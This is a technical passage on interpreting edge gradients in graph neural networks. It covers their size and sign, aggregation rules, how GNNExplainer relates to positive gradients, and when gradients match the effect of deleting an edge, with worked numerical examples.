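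Sizes are also hard to compare between models. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 10 in a model without biases makes every logit gradient ten times larger but leaves every predicted class unchanged. Gradients also depend on the number of layers, $L$. He and colleagues prove that in a linear GNN without biases, the layerwise gradients within any one layer add up to the output. Ordinary gradients sum over layers, so they add up to $L$ times the output if self-loops also have weights. In the two-node model, the gradients are 7 and 1 for the two directions of the edge and 5 and 3 for the self-loops, which add up to 16, twice the output of 8. So larger gradients in a deeper model are not evidence that it relies more on its edges.

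Many users divide all the scores by the largest one, which preserves their order and ratios within a prediction. For a two-class model with one logit, this also cancels the factor $p(1-p)$, so logits and probabilities give the same scaled scores. But it removes the overall level. The top edge gets a score of 1 whether its gradient was 5 or 0.0001, so a drawing of the graph always seems to contain an important edge. Division can also fail for very confident predictions. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 once the logit exceeds about 17, so the computed gradients of the probability are all 0 and the division is undefined.

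### Weighted graphs

If edges have weights other than 1, such as sums of money or frequencies of contact, the gradient and the gradient times the weight are different quantities. Suppose a model sums its messages, each multiplied by its edge weight, and it has a message of 4 along an edge of weight 0.1 and a message of 0.5 along an edge of weight 10. The logit is $0.4+5=5.4$.

| Edge weight | Message | Gradient | Gradient × weight | Deletion effect |
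|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |

The gradient ranks the light edge first because it measures the effect of one more unit of weight, which would make that edge eleven times as heavy. Gradient times weight measures the effect of a proportional change, so raising the weight by 1% changes the output by about a hundredth of the product. The product also does not depend on the unit of the weights, whereas switching from euros to thousands of euros, with the model's parameters adjusted to match, multiplies the gradient by 1,000. The gradient is better for finding where an extra euro would have the most effect, and the product for finding which existing payments drive the prediction.

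In *Explain Graph Neural Networks to Understand Weighted Graph Features in Node Classification*, Li and Saúde (2020) score edges by the gradient without multiplying it by the edge weight. They differentiate the logit of the node's correct class with respect to each edge weight, set negative gradients to zero, divide by the maximum and keep the top $k$ edges.

Their model also divides each weight by the sum $S$ of all the weights into the receiving node, which changes what the gradient means. The node then receives a weighted average $a$ of its neighbours' messages $m_u$, and the derivative with respect to a raw weight $e_u$ is

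$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial e_u} = \frac{m_u - a}{S}.$$

The gradient now measures how far a message lies from the average. In the example, $a$ is 0.53, and the gradients are 0.34 for the light edge and −0.003 for the heavy one. The heavy edge supplies 93% of the average, and removing it would raise $a$ to 4. Setting negative gradients to zero would still drop this edge from the explanation. Multiplying each gradient by its edge's weight doesn't solve this, because the products for the edges into a node always add up to zero. In this example they are 0.034 and −0.034.

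### What a gradient near zero can mean

| Reason | Where the zero comes from | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| No message | The sender's vector, or its product with $W$, is zero | Look at the size of the message |
| Inactive unit | A ReLU receives a negative sum and blocks the gradient | Look at the sensitivity of the receiving node |
| Saturated output | The probability is close to 0 or 1 | Differentiate the logit or the margin |
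| Cancellation | Layerwise gradients offset each other, or the message equals the average | Compute the gradient for each layer, or the messages before averaging |
| Irrelevance | The output is the same with and without the edge, whatever happens to the other edges | Delete the edge, alone and together with others |

The gradient is most misleading when a unit is inactive. Suppose a node adds the messages 2 and −3 and passes the sum through a ReLU. The sum is −1, so the output is 0 and both edges have a gradient of 0. Removing the edge with the message 2 changes nothing, but removing the other raises the output to 2. He et al. note that when a unit is inactive, the gradient can't show what an edge would do on an active path. Edges that can substitute for one another may also all have gradients near zero.

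Trained models rarely give irrelevant edges a gradient of exactly zero, so users need a threshold below which they treat an edge as irrelevant. In one synthetic experiment, He and colleagues set it at 0.001. A suitable threshold depends on whether the gradients are of the probability or the logit. At a logit of 6, a threshold of 0.001 on probability gradients would discard edges with logit gradients of up to 0.4.

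### Does the size add anything to the sign?

In a linear model, the size of an edge gradient gives information that its sign doesn't. In the first section's example, the gradients 3 and 1 have the same sign, but only removing the edge with a gradient of 3 flips the prediction.

The evidence from trained networks is less direct. He and colleagues found that GNNExplainer's masks often resemble those produced by a rule that gives 1 to every edge with a positive gradient and 0 to the rest. They infer that GNNExplainer is insensitive to gradient size, and suggest that this may be why raw gradients beat it on some real datasets. That is plausible, but raw gradients also keep more information about sign, because they rank negative edges below irrelevant ones, whereas GNNExplainer pushes both towards zero. GNNExplainer also penalises large masks. Because of these other differences, the comparison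 doesn't isolate the effect of gradient size.

Nerini and colleagues provide some evidence about the size of a gradient without its sign. Their "pertinence" score is the share of steps at which deleting edges in an explainer's order lowers the output more than deleting them in random order. In node classification, Saliency scored 0.68 and Input×Gradient scored 0.86, while random orderings score about 0.5. On unweighted edges, the two methods should give each edge the same value unless Saliency discards the sign, as it does by default in Captum. If that explains the gap, ranking edges by absolute size still beats chance but does much worse than ranking them by signed gradient, because it mixes negative edges with positive ones.

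Wang and colleagues report that flipping the entries with the smallest absolute gradients preserved more of the graphs' usefulness than random flips at a similar level of protection. But their random baseline flipped at least 10% of all node pairs on average, while the budget for their method was a share of the existing edges, so the number of flips could differ greatly between the two. A cleaner test would be to shuffle the gradient sizes among edges whose gradients have the same sign and check whether the new ranking predicts deletion effects any worse.

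## What does the sign of an edge gradient say?

A positive edge gradient means that slightly increasing the edge's weight would raise the chosen output, and a negative one means that the increase would lower the output. Daza and colleagues contrast this with explanation masks, whose values between 0 and 1 can mark an edge as relevant or irrelevant but don't show whether it raises or lowers the output.

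A layerwise gradient is the dot product of the message and the output's sensitivity to the receiving node, so its sign depends on both. If both are single numbers, its sign is the product of their signs. For example, if an edge carries the message −2 to a node whose value the next layer multiplies by −3, the gradient is 6, so the negative message is positive evidence. The ordinary gradient is the sum of the layerwise gradients, so its sign shows only the net effect. An edge with layerwise gradients of 5 and −4 has an ordinary gradient of 1, even though it works against the output in one of the two layers.

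Applying a strictly increasing function to the output can change the size of an edge gradient but not its sign, because it multiplies every gradient by a positive number. For example, the signs stay the same if we multiply all the logits by 10, or if we switch from the logit to the probability in a model with a single logit. But the sign does depend on which output we differentiate and on how the model combines messages.

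### Class scores, losses and the two classes of a binary model

The three-neighbour sum model from earlier has messages of 2, −1 and 0, a logit of 1 and a probability of 0.73 for the positive class. The same three edges have these gradients:

| Quantity differentiated | Edge from $a$ | Edge from $b$ | Edge from $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the positive class | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Probability of the positive class | 0.39 | −0.20 | 0 |
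| Probability of the negative class | −0.39 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Loss, if the label is positive | −0.54 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Loss, if the label is negative | 1.46 | −0.73 | 0 |

A binary classifier's two class probabilities add up to 1, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount. In Debian's copy of *captum.py*, PyTorch Geometric turns the classifier's output $p$ into the pair $(1-p,\,p)$, and the class index that the user explains selects one of the two. Explaining class 0 therefore gives the same numbers as explaining class 1, with every sign reversed. A positive sign means "towards class 1" if the user always explains class 1, but "towards the prediction" if the user explains whichever class the model predicted. In the second case, the same colour in two drawings can stand for opposite classes.

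The sign of a loss gradient also depends on the label. An edge that supports the prediction has a negative loss gradient at a correctly classified node but, in a binary model, a positive one at a misclassified node. Pooling signed loss gradients over many nodes, for example from the GRAD baseline of Ying and colleagues, mixes the two cases.

### More than two classes

With several classes, an edge can raise the logit of the predicted class and still make that class less likely. This happens, for example, when a model gives classes A, B and C the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an edge raises their logits at rates of 1, 3 and 0.

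| Output | Edge gradient |
|---|---|
| Logit of A | 1 |
| Logit of A minus logit of B | −2 |
| Logit of A minus logit of C | 1 |
| Probability of A | −0.3 |

The probability gradient is negative because the edge raises the logit of A by less than 1.5, the probability-weighted average increase over all classes. The gradient of A's log-odds has the same sign as the gradient of its probability, because log-odds increase with probability.

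The difference between two logits is the right output for explaining why the model predicts A rather than B, and the probability or log-odds of A is the right one for explaining why it predicts A rather than anything else. The logit of A alone is not suited to either question, so its gradient is weak grounds for calling an edge "positive evidence for A".

### Sums, averages and the neighbour below the average

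Suppose a node has two neighbours that send the messages 3 and 1, and the model takes their mean. If the edge weights count towards the divisor, the output is

$$\frac{3\,\omega_a+1\,\omega_b}{\omega_a+\omega_b},$$

which is 2 when both weights are 1. The derivatives there are $(3-2)/2=0.5$ for the first edge and $(1-2)/2=-0.5$ for the second. The second neighbour sends a positive message, yet its edge gets a negative sign because the message lies below the average and pulls it down. Removing the edge would indeed raise the output, from 2 to 3.

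Under this kind of averaging, the sign shows only whether a neighbour's message is above or below the average. Messages of −1 and −3 would give the same gradients, 0.5 and −0.5, although both messages are now negative. When all the weights are 1, the gradients of the edges into a node add up to zero, so at least one is negative unless all the messages are equal. For example, if the messages were 3 and 2.9, the second edge would have a gradient of −0.025.

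The result changes if the weight enters after the model has fixed the divisor, as the edge mask in PyTorch Geometric does. The gradients for the messages 3 and 1 are then 1.5 and 0.5. Here are the two edges under several aggregation rules:

| Aggregation | Output | Edge with message 3 | Edge with message 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Mean, weight outside the divisor | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
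| Mean, weight in the divisor | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| GCN, weight in the degrees | 1.63 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Maximum | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The GCN row assumes that the target's feature is 0 and its two neighbours have no other edges. It falls between the sum and the mean because the gradient is the normalised message minus half the average normalised message (self-loop included), by the earlier formula for weights that enter before normalisation. An edge therefore gets a positive sign if its message exceeds half the average, whereas in the mean model it must exceed the whole average. So in a GCN whose weights count towards the degrees, a negative sign can mean either that a neighbour's message opposes the class or that it supports the class only weakly and dilutes stronger support. Looking at the message itself, or applying the weight after normalisation, distinguishes these cases.

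### Conventions that discard the sign

Many explanations never show a sign, because their authors or their software removed it. Applied to the gradients 2, −1 and 0, the common conventions give:

| Convention | Result | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 2, 1, 0 | Simonyan and colleagues for pixels; Wang and colleagues for edges and absent edges; Captum's Saliency by default |
| Squared norm | 4, 1, 0 | Baldassarre and Azizpour for node and edge features |
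| Negative values set to zero | 2, 0, 0 | Li and Saúde for edge weights; Pope and colleagues for node features |

Ranking edges by the absolute value or square of their gradients can put an edge that opposes the prediction at the top. That's acceptable for finding the edges the output is sensitive to, but it's a poor way to choose a subgraph that is meant to support the prediction. Setting negative gradients to zero avoids this problem but makes opposing edges indistinguishable from irrelevant ones.

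Guided backpropagation, which Baldassarre and Azizpour also tested, clips negative gradients during the backward pass rather than at the end. This can also erase positive evidence. Suppose the receiving node in the example with message −2 and sensitivity −3 has an active ReLU. Guided backpropagation replaces the sensitivity with 0, so the edge scores 0 although its gradient is 6.

Baldassarre and Azizpour's toy disease problem shows what a sign can add. They asked why a healthy person becomes infected. The squared gradient gave high relevance to the person's own initial state but didn't show whether that state raised or lowered the prediction. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the inputs one layer at a time, gave that state a negative contribution because the person was healthy at the start. It gave positive contributions to the sick neighbour and to the fact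 that their contact was real rather than virtual. This is closer to how a person would describe an infection, but the sign isn't the only difference between the methods. Relevance propagation also measures contributions rather than sensitivities.

Software defaults are worth checking before interpreting signs in a plot, because they may remove the sign. PyTorch Geometric's `CaptumExplainer` passes on only the options that the user supplies, so with Saliency it inherits Captum's default of returning absolute values. A user can get signed edge gradients with `CaptumExplainer('Saliency', abs=False)` or with `InputXGradient`, which multiplies each gradient by an edge mask entry that PyTorch Geometric sets to 1.

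### GNNExplainer follows the sign

GNNExplainer never displays a gradient, but its masks depend heavily on the signs of edge gradients. Ying and colleagues define the best explanation as the subgraph $G_S$ that has the highest mutual information with the prediction $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S}\; H(Y)-H(Y\mid G_S).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and I leave out the node features, which GNNExplainer can select in the same way.

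 The trained model fixes $H(Y)$, so the task is to find the subgraph that leaves the least uncertainty. A graph has too many subgraphs to try them all, so GNNExplainer gives each edge a mask value $\omega_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 and improves all the values by gradient descent. The objective that most software minimises, as He and colleagues write it, is

$$-\log P(Y=y\mid\Omega)\;+\;\alpha\sum_{(i,j)}\omega_{ij}\;+\;\beta H(\Omega).$$

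Here $\Omega$ is the whole mask and $y$ is the class to explain. The first term rewards a high probability for that class, the second penalises large masks, and the third pushes each value towards 0 or 1.

For a binary model with logit $z$ and probability $p$ for the class, the derivative of the first two terms with respect to one mask value is

$$-(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial\omega_{ij}}+\alpha.$$

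Gradient descent raises the mask value when this derivative is negative, which happens only when the edge gradient is positive and large enough to outweigh $\alpha$. Each step of GNNExplainer therefore computes edge gradients on the graph with the mask's current weights applied.

He and colleagues turn this into two propositions. Proposition 4.1 states that, for a linear model with one sum layer, the mutual information is highest when the subgraph contains exactly the edges with positive gradients. The proof is that the logit is the sum of the remaining messages, so keeping the positive ones and dropping the negative ones makes it as large as possible. In the three-neighbour example, the best mask keeps the edge from $a$ and drops the edge from $b$. This raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.88, so the model is more confident on the explanation than on the full graph.

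Proposition 4.2 covers deeper and nonlinear models, one edge at a time. The best mask value for an edge is 1 if the gradient of $z$ with respect to the edge's weight is positive at every weight from 0 to 1, and 0 if the gradient is negative at every weight in that range. This is again because the logit only rises or only falls as the weight increases, and the probability rises and falls with the logit. The condition is strong, since the gradient's sign can change as the weight decreases to 0. The proposition also holds all other edges fixed, whereas GNNExplainer adjusts all edges together, a limitation He and colleagues acknowledge.

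Proposition 4.2 also relies on replacing the entropy with the log-probability of a chosen class. Suppose two edges carry the messages 6 and −5, so the logit is 1. Fading out the first edge lowers the logit to −5, which makes the prediction far more certain but switches it to the other class. An explainer that only minimised uncertainty would drop this edge despite its positive gradient. Ying and colleagues' practical version avoids this because it explains a specified class.

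GNNExplainer gives low mask values both to edges that oppose the prediction and to edges with almost no influence on it. The size penalty pulls every mask value down at the same rate, so an edge whose gradient is close to zero ends up with a value near 0. The entropy penalty has no effect at 1/2, the average starting value, but once a value moves away from 1/2, the penalty speeds up its movement towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.

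He and colleagues' much cheaper imitation, Positive Gradients, gives an edge the value 1 if its gradient exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise.

### The Negative Evidence experiment

He and colleagues tested the first proposition on a task introduced in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021). Each graph has 2,000 nodes: 10 red, 10 blue and the rest grey. The model must predict whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. For a node with a red majority, edges from red neighbours are positive evidence, edges from blue neighbours are negative evidence, and edges from grey neighbours are irrelevant.

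He and colleagues trained a one-layer linear sum model without bias terms on four such graphs, and it classified every node in a fifth graph correctly. The edge gradients recovered all three kinds of edge. GNNExplainer kept the positive evidence but assigned values near zero to the other two kinds.

They compared masks by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional. The similarity between Positive Gradients and GNNExplainer averaged 0.9979 over the test nodes, with a standard deviation of 0.0029. They chose settings to fit the theory, switching off the entropy term, setting both $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ to 0.001, and using a high learning rate so that GNNExplainer would converge. The result confirms the proposition where its assumptions hold, but doesn't show how GNNExplainer behaves with its usual settings.

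GNNExplainer can still find negative evidence if the user reverses the target class. If the target is "blue" at a node with a red majority, it keeps the blue edges. He and colleagues subtracted this second mask from the first, which gives positive values to red edges and negative values to blue ones. The difference had an average cosine similarity of 0.9741 (standard deviation 0.0315) with the raw edge gradients. So two full optimisations give approximately the same result as one backward pass. The task can't test whether they also recover gradient sizes, because all red neighbours send the same message, as do all blue ones.

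### Three colours, and no negative signs

In a second version of the task, nodes could be red, blue or green, and the model had one logit per colour. Positive Gradients and GNNExplainer still agreed almost perfectly, with an average similarity of 0.9977. But edges from the other colours no longer had negative gradients. He and colleagues explain that the model can now learn the positive evidence for each class separately, so a blue neighbour raises the blue logit without changing the red one.

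The negative evidence still affects the prediction, though. Suppose each coloured neighbour adds 1 to the logit of its own colour, and a node has two red neighbours and one blue one. The logits for red, blue and green are 2, 1 and 0, and the probability of red is 0.67.

| Output | Edge from a red neighbour | Edge from the blue neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of red | 1 | 0 |
| Logit of red minus logit of blue | 1 | −1 |
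| Probability of red | 0.22 | −0.16 |

Removing the blue edge would raise the probability of red to 0.79, but the edge would seem irrelevant from the logit of red alone. The problem can't be detected from the high similarity between the two masks, because Positive Gradients assigns 0 to both negative and irrelevant edges.

### Deeper models and real data

GNNExplainer agrees less closely with Positive Gradients on a harder synthetic task called Infection. Each graph has 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected, and the model predicts how many steps along directed edges separate a node from the nearest infected one. He and colleagues trained a four-layer sum model with ReLUs, which again made no errors on the test graph, and ran GNNExplainer with PyTorch Geometric's default parameters. GNNExplainer's masks had an average cosine similarity of 0.8472 with Positive Gradients (standard deviation 0.0672).

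That number overstates the agreement, because masks without negative entries always have some similarity to each other. If half of the edges have positive gradients, a mask of all ones has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with Positive Gradients, and a mask of uniformly random values has about 0.61. The agreement on Infection is well above both values, but GNNExplainer's mask clearly isn't just a copy of the signs.

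He and colleagues trained 120 models on real data, combining three architectures, including the GCN, with one to five layers and eight datasets. Five of the datasets are citation or website networks, two contain molecules and proteins, and one contains sentences as graphs. For one paper in Cora and a two-layer GCN, the similarity was 0.9570. Their plots for all the models show that the average similarity varies with the dataset, architecture and depth.

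If GNNExplainer highlights the same edges as the positive gradients, that is only weak confirmation, because both methods depend on the same derivatives. The two methods can also agree when the model is inaccurate. Accuracy was about 80 to 84% on Cora but only 24 to 65% on the three website networks, and two of the sentence models did no better than chance. In an inaccurate model, an edge with a positive gradient still raises the score, but it may have little to do with the right answer.

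## When does the gradient match the effect of deleting the edge?

Let $f(\omega)$ again be the output as a function of one edge's weight, with all other edges fixed. If setting the weight to 0 is the same as removing the edge, the deletion effect is the integral of the slope:

$$f(1)-f(0)=\int_0^1 f'(\omega)\,d\omega.$$

The deletion effect is therefore the average slope between 0 and 1, whereas the edge gradient is the slope at weight 1. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, derive the same relation for inputs in general. They call gradients local attributions and deletion effects global ones, and note that the two match only in linear models. For a single edge, the two match if the output is linear in that edge's weight. Both numbers describe the trained model, not the effect of removing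 the connection in the real world.

The gradient and the deletion effect can have opposite signs only if the slope changes sign at some weight between 0 and 1, because otherwise the integral has the same sign as the slope.

Even when $f$ is curved, the gradient can therefore give the same signs and ranking as deletion. For example, suppose a one-layer model averages the messages of $n$ neighbours and divides by the sum of the edge weights. The slope never changes sign, and the deletion effect is exactly $n/(n-1)$ times the gradient. For the messages 3 and 1 from the previous section, the gradients are 0.5 and −0.5, and the deletion effects are 1 and −1. The factor is the same for every edge into the node, so both measures rank those edges in the same order.

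### One layer at a time

He and colleagues prove that layerwise edge gradients always equal layerwise deletion effects in a linear GNN (their Proposition 4.4 and Corollary 4.5). The proof splits the output into walks. A walk starts at a node's input features, follows one edge per layer, and reaches the target after the last layer. Self-loops count as edges. In a linear sum model without biases, the output is a sum over all such walks $\pi=(j_0,\dots,j_L)$ with $j_L=v$:

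$$z_v=\sum_{\pi}\Big(\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\omega^{(\ell)}_{j_{\ell-1}j_\ell}\Big)\,W^{(L)}\cdots W^{(1)}x_{j_0}.$$

For example, let an undirected edge join two nodes with features $x_u=0.75$ and $x_v=-1$. Both nodes have self-loops, the model has two linear sum layers with $W=1$, all edge weights are 1, and the target is $v$. Four walks end at $v$:

| Walk | Contribution | Layers in which it crosses the edge between $u$ and $v$ |
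|---|---|---|
| $v\to v\to v$ | −1 | None |
| $u\to v\to v$ | 0.75 | Layer 1 |
| $u\to u\to v$ | 0.75 | Layer 2 |
| $v\to u\to v$ | −1 | Layers 1 and 2 |

They add up to an output of −0.5.

We can group the walks by the edge they use in one particular layer. Each walk uses exactly one edge there, so it belongs to one group. Setting that layer's copy of an edge weight to 0 removes the edge's group and leaves the other walks unchanged. The weight multiplies every walk in the group exactly once, so the derivative with respect to it is the group's total. The gradient therefore equals the deletion effect, and the group totals add up to the output. In layer 2 of the example, the direction $u\to v$ has a total of $0.75-1=-0.25$ and the self-loop at $v$ has a total of $-1+0.75=-0.25$. These again add up to −0.5.

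No walk contains two edges from the same layer, so removing any $n$ edges from one layer changes the output by exactly the sum of their gradients. Ancona and colleagues call this property Sensitivity-$n$.

The result holds for the logit but not for the probability, which isn't linear in the weights. It also requires fixed coefficients on the messages, so in a GCN it applies when deletion removes the edge's message without recomputing the degrees. With biases, the gradient still equals the effect of deletion, but the gradients no longer add up to the whole output because part of it comes from the biases.

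Layerwise deletion is useful for tracing messages inside the network, but it doesn't correspond to any change in the input graph, because a molecule can't have a bond in the first layer and lack it in the second. We have to remove the bond from every layer at once to find out what the model would predict without it.

### The same edge in every layer

When both layers of the example share one weight $\omega$ for the edge between $u$ and $v$, the output is

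$$f(\omega)=-1+1.5\,\omega-\omega^2.$$

The slope is $1.5-2\omega$, so the gradient at $\omega=1$ is −0.5. But the output is −0.5 with the edge and −1 without it, so the deletion effect is +0.5. Judged by its gradient, the edge looks like negative evidence, although removing it lowers the output.

| What changes | Gradient | Deletion effect |
|---|---|---|
| The copy in layer 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| The copy in layer 2 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
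| The edge itself, in both layers | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The theorem holds in each layer, and the sign for the whole edge is still wrong. The cause is the walk $v\to u\to v$, which crosses the edge twice and contributes $-\omega^2$. Deletion removes this walk once, but the gradient counts it twice, because the derivative of $\omega^2$ at 1 is 2. In general, let $c_k$ be the total contribution of the walks that cross an edge $k$ times. Then, for a linear sum model,

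$$\text{gradient}=\sum_{k\ge1}k\,c_k,\qquad \text{deletion effect}=\sum_{k\ge1}c_k.$$

Here $c_1=1.5$ and $c_2=-1$, which gives $1.5-2=-0.5$ for the gradient and $1.5-1=0.5$ for the deletion effect.

Scoring the two directions separately avoids the problem in this model, because a two-step walk can't use the same direction twice. The gradient is 0.5 for $u\to v$ and −1 for $v\to u$, and both equal the deletion effects. Adding them to score the undirected edge brings the error back. With three layers, even the gradient for a single direction can have the wrong sign, because the walk $u\to v\to u\to v$ crosses $u\to v$ twice. In a directed graph with no cycles other than self-loops, no walk can return to an edge between two different nodes, so a linear sum model's gradients for these edges match the deletion effects at any depth. The gradients for self-loops may not match, because a walk can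 cross the same self-loop in several layers.

### Networks with ReLUs

A ReLU network behaves like a linear one as long as no unit switches between active and inactive. The layerwise result therefore holds exactly for an edge if lowering its weight to 0 in that layer switches no unit. Suppose a node adds the messages 2 and −1 and applies a ReLU, for an output of 1. Deleting the edge with the message −1 raises the output from 1 to 2, which matches its gradient of −1. The edge with the message 2 has a gradient of 2, but deleting it turns the unit off and lowers the output by only 1.

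To say something about ReLU networks in general, He and colleagues assume that each unit is active independently of the others with the same probability $\rho$. On average, a ReLU then just multiplies the signal by $\rho$, and the expected output is

$$\mathbb E[z_v]=\sum_{(i,j)}\rho^{L}\,\tilde C^{(\ell)}(i,j),$$

where $\tilde C^{(\ell)}(i,j)$ is the layerwise gradient in the same network with its ReLUs taken out. (Their last layer has no ReLU, so the exponent should be $L-1$. This doesn't matter for comparing edges, since all of them share the factor.)

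Xu, Li and colleagues (2018) used a version of this assumption in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* to show that, in expectation, the influence of one node's features on another in a GCN follows a random walk. They called their assumptions "somewhat simplifying" but found that heat maps from trained GCNs came close to the theory. The heat maps show sensitivity to node features, so they don't test what happens when an edge is deleted. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, calls a related independence assumption unrealistic because it makes the active paths independent of the input data.

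That objection is especially serious for deletion, because deleting an edge changes the input, and the gradient misestimates the effect when this change switches units on or off. Assuming that the switching doesn't depend on the input leaves out this source of error. The formula also averages over random patterns of activity, whereas an explanation concerns one prediction with one pattern. The formula gives a reason to expect the linear result to be roughly right in many ReLU networks, but this has to be tested by experiment.

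### Edges that can replace one another

The gradient can also match the deletion effect exactly and still be misleading. Suppose a model's output is $\min(1,\omega_a+\omega_b)$, which is 1 when at least one of two edges is present and 0 when neither is. A GNN can compute this with one ReLU. The receiving node has a bias of 1, each edge carries the message −1, and the readout subtracts the unit's output from 1.

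| Edges present | Output |
|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | 1 |
| Only $a$ | 1 |
| Only $b$ | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

With both edges present, the unit is inactive, so both gradients are 0. Deleting either edge alone changes nothing, so both deletion effects are also 0, but deleting both edges removes the entire output. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) use a small network of this kind to show that gradients and single deletions both fail once the inputs have saturated the output. For example, if a molecule has two bonds that are each enough for a "toxic" prediction, both bonds would look irrelevant by either measure.

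Deleting edges one after another reveals the redundancy, because $b$ has a deletion effect of 1 once $a$ has been deleted. If there are more substitutes, the output changes only when the last one is deleted.

A single edge can saturate the output as well. If the output is $\min(1,2\omega)$, the gradient at $\omega = 1$ is 0, even though deleting the edge lowers the output by 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) treats this as a basic failure of gradients. Integrated gradients avoid it by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input.

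### Edges that work together

The effects of two edges add up only if the edges don't interact. Write $f(\omega_a,\omega_b)$ for the output and define the interaction as

$$I=f(1,1)-f(1,0)-f(0,1)+f(0,0).$$

If $d_a$ and $d_b$ are the deletion effects of the single edges, deleting both has the effect $d_a+d_b-I$.

| Output | $d_a$ and $d_b$ | Their sum | Effect of deleting both | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
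| $\omega_a+\omega_b$ | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| $\min(1,\omega_a+\omega_b)$ | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| $\omega_a\,\omega_b$ | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Products like the one in the last row occur even in linear GNNs, since every walk multiplies the weights of the edges it crosses. *GOAt* (Lu, Mills and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a term $10A_{11}A_{12}A_{23}$, where each $A$ is 1 if an edge is present. When all three edges are present, deleting any one reduces the term from 10 to 0, so each edge has a gradient and a deletion effect of 10, and the three scores add up to 30. The GOAt method gives each edge a third of the term, or 10/3, so the scores add up to 10 but no longer predict the effect of deleting one edge.

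The two copies of the edge in the counterexample interact in the same way. Deleting either copy alone has an effect of −0.25, and their interaction is −1, so deleting both has an effect of $-0.25-0.25+1=0.5$. An edge in a multilayer GNN is effectively a group of edges, one or more per layer, and adding their individual effects can give the wrong sign for the effect of deleting the whole group.

In general, no set of scores can predict the effect of removing every possible subset of inputs, because one number per input can't describe how inputs interact. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compare, which include single deletions and the gradient times the input, predict all of these effects only if the model behaves linearly.

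Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, treat two bonds of a molecule's nitro group as a unit and report that the unit contributes more than the two bonds do separately. They call this synergy and suggest that the group loses its meaning when split. But their formulas measure contributions by deletion, and a joint deletion effect larger than the sum of the separate effects means that $I$ is negative, as it is for edges that can replace one another. If the model needed both bonds to recognise the group, deleting either one would already lose the effect, so the joint effect would be smaller than the sum. Claims about synergy therefore depend on whether the researcher adds edges to an empty graph or deletes them from a full one.

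Chen and colleagues' method, SeeExplainer, first divides the graph into groups of nearby nodes, built around nodes with many edges. It then deletes each group and each edge between groups, and keeps those whose deletion has a larger effect than deleting a single edge of the graph has on average. They also tested the groups and the edges between them as separate explanations. They measured fidelity as the drop in the output when the explanation is removed, minus the drop when only the explanation remains. For one model on MUTAG, a dataset of molecules, the full explanation scored 64.2, the groups alone 16.1, and the edges between groups alone 11.5.

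Across ten datasets and two architectures, the full explanation scored higher than the sum of its parts in 11 of 20 cases and lower in the other nine. This is consistent with interactions of both signs but doesn't isolate them, because the full explanation also contains more of the graph than either part, and fidelity combines two different changes to the input.

For node classification, Xian, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *GISExplainer* that adding up edge scores is unreliable for scoring a subgraph, because edges can interact negatively. They build a connected subgraph one edge at a time and evaluate coalitions of edges as they go. They have to sample the coalitions because even 20 edges have more than a million subsets. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) avoids sampling by using the fact that many possible interactions in a GNN are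 absent, but it scores nodes rather than edges.

### How well the two match in trained networks

He and colleagues compared layerwise gradients with layerwise deletion effects in trained ReLU networks. On their synthetic Infection task, where a four-layer model predicts the distance to the nearest infected node, the gradients and deletion effects had very high cosine similarity in every layer. They repeated the comparison on the 120 models trained on real data. These include GCNs, graph attention networks (GATs), which learn how much weight to give each neighbour, and graph isomorphism networks (GINs), which pass the summed messages through a small neural network. He and colleagues conclude that the results support the corollary beyond linear models.

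However, cosine similarity can be high even when signs disagree, because the largest scores dominate it. The lists (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, although they disagree on the sign of one of the two edges. A layerwise comparison also can't detect the problem with shared weights. In the counterexample, the layerwise gradients and deletion effects are identical, so their similarity is 1, but the whole edge still gets the wrong sign.

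Ancona and colleagues' experiments on images and text suggest that the match depends on the model. In a small image classifier with tanh units, the gradient times the input came closer than the other gradient-based methods to the effect of deleting a single input. In Inception V3, a much larger image network, all the gradient-based methods predicted the sign of the effect poorly. Most GNNs have only a few layers, so the match may be better in them, but experiments on images and text are only indirect evidence about edges.

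The most relevant evidence on whole edges comes from He and colleagues, who lowered the edge weights from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and computed the edge gradients at each value to see how often they changed sign. In node classification, only a small percentage of edges changed sign, with slightly more in the more nonlinear networks. In graph classification, almost all of them did. For most networks, as the weight fell, more gradients went from positive to negative than from negative to positive.

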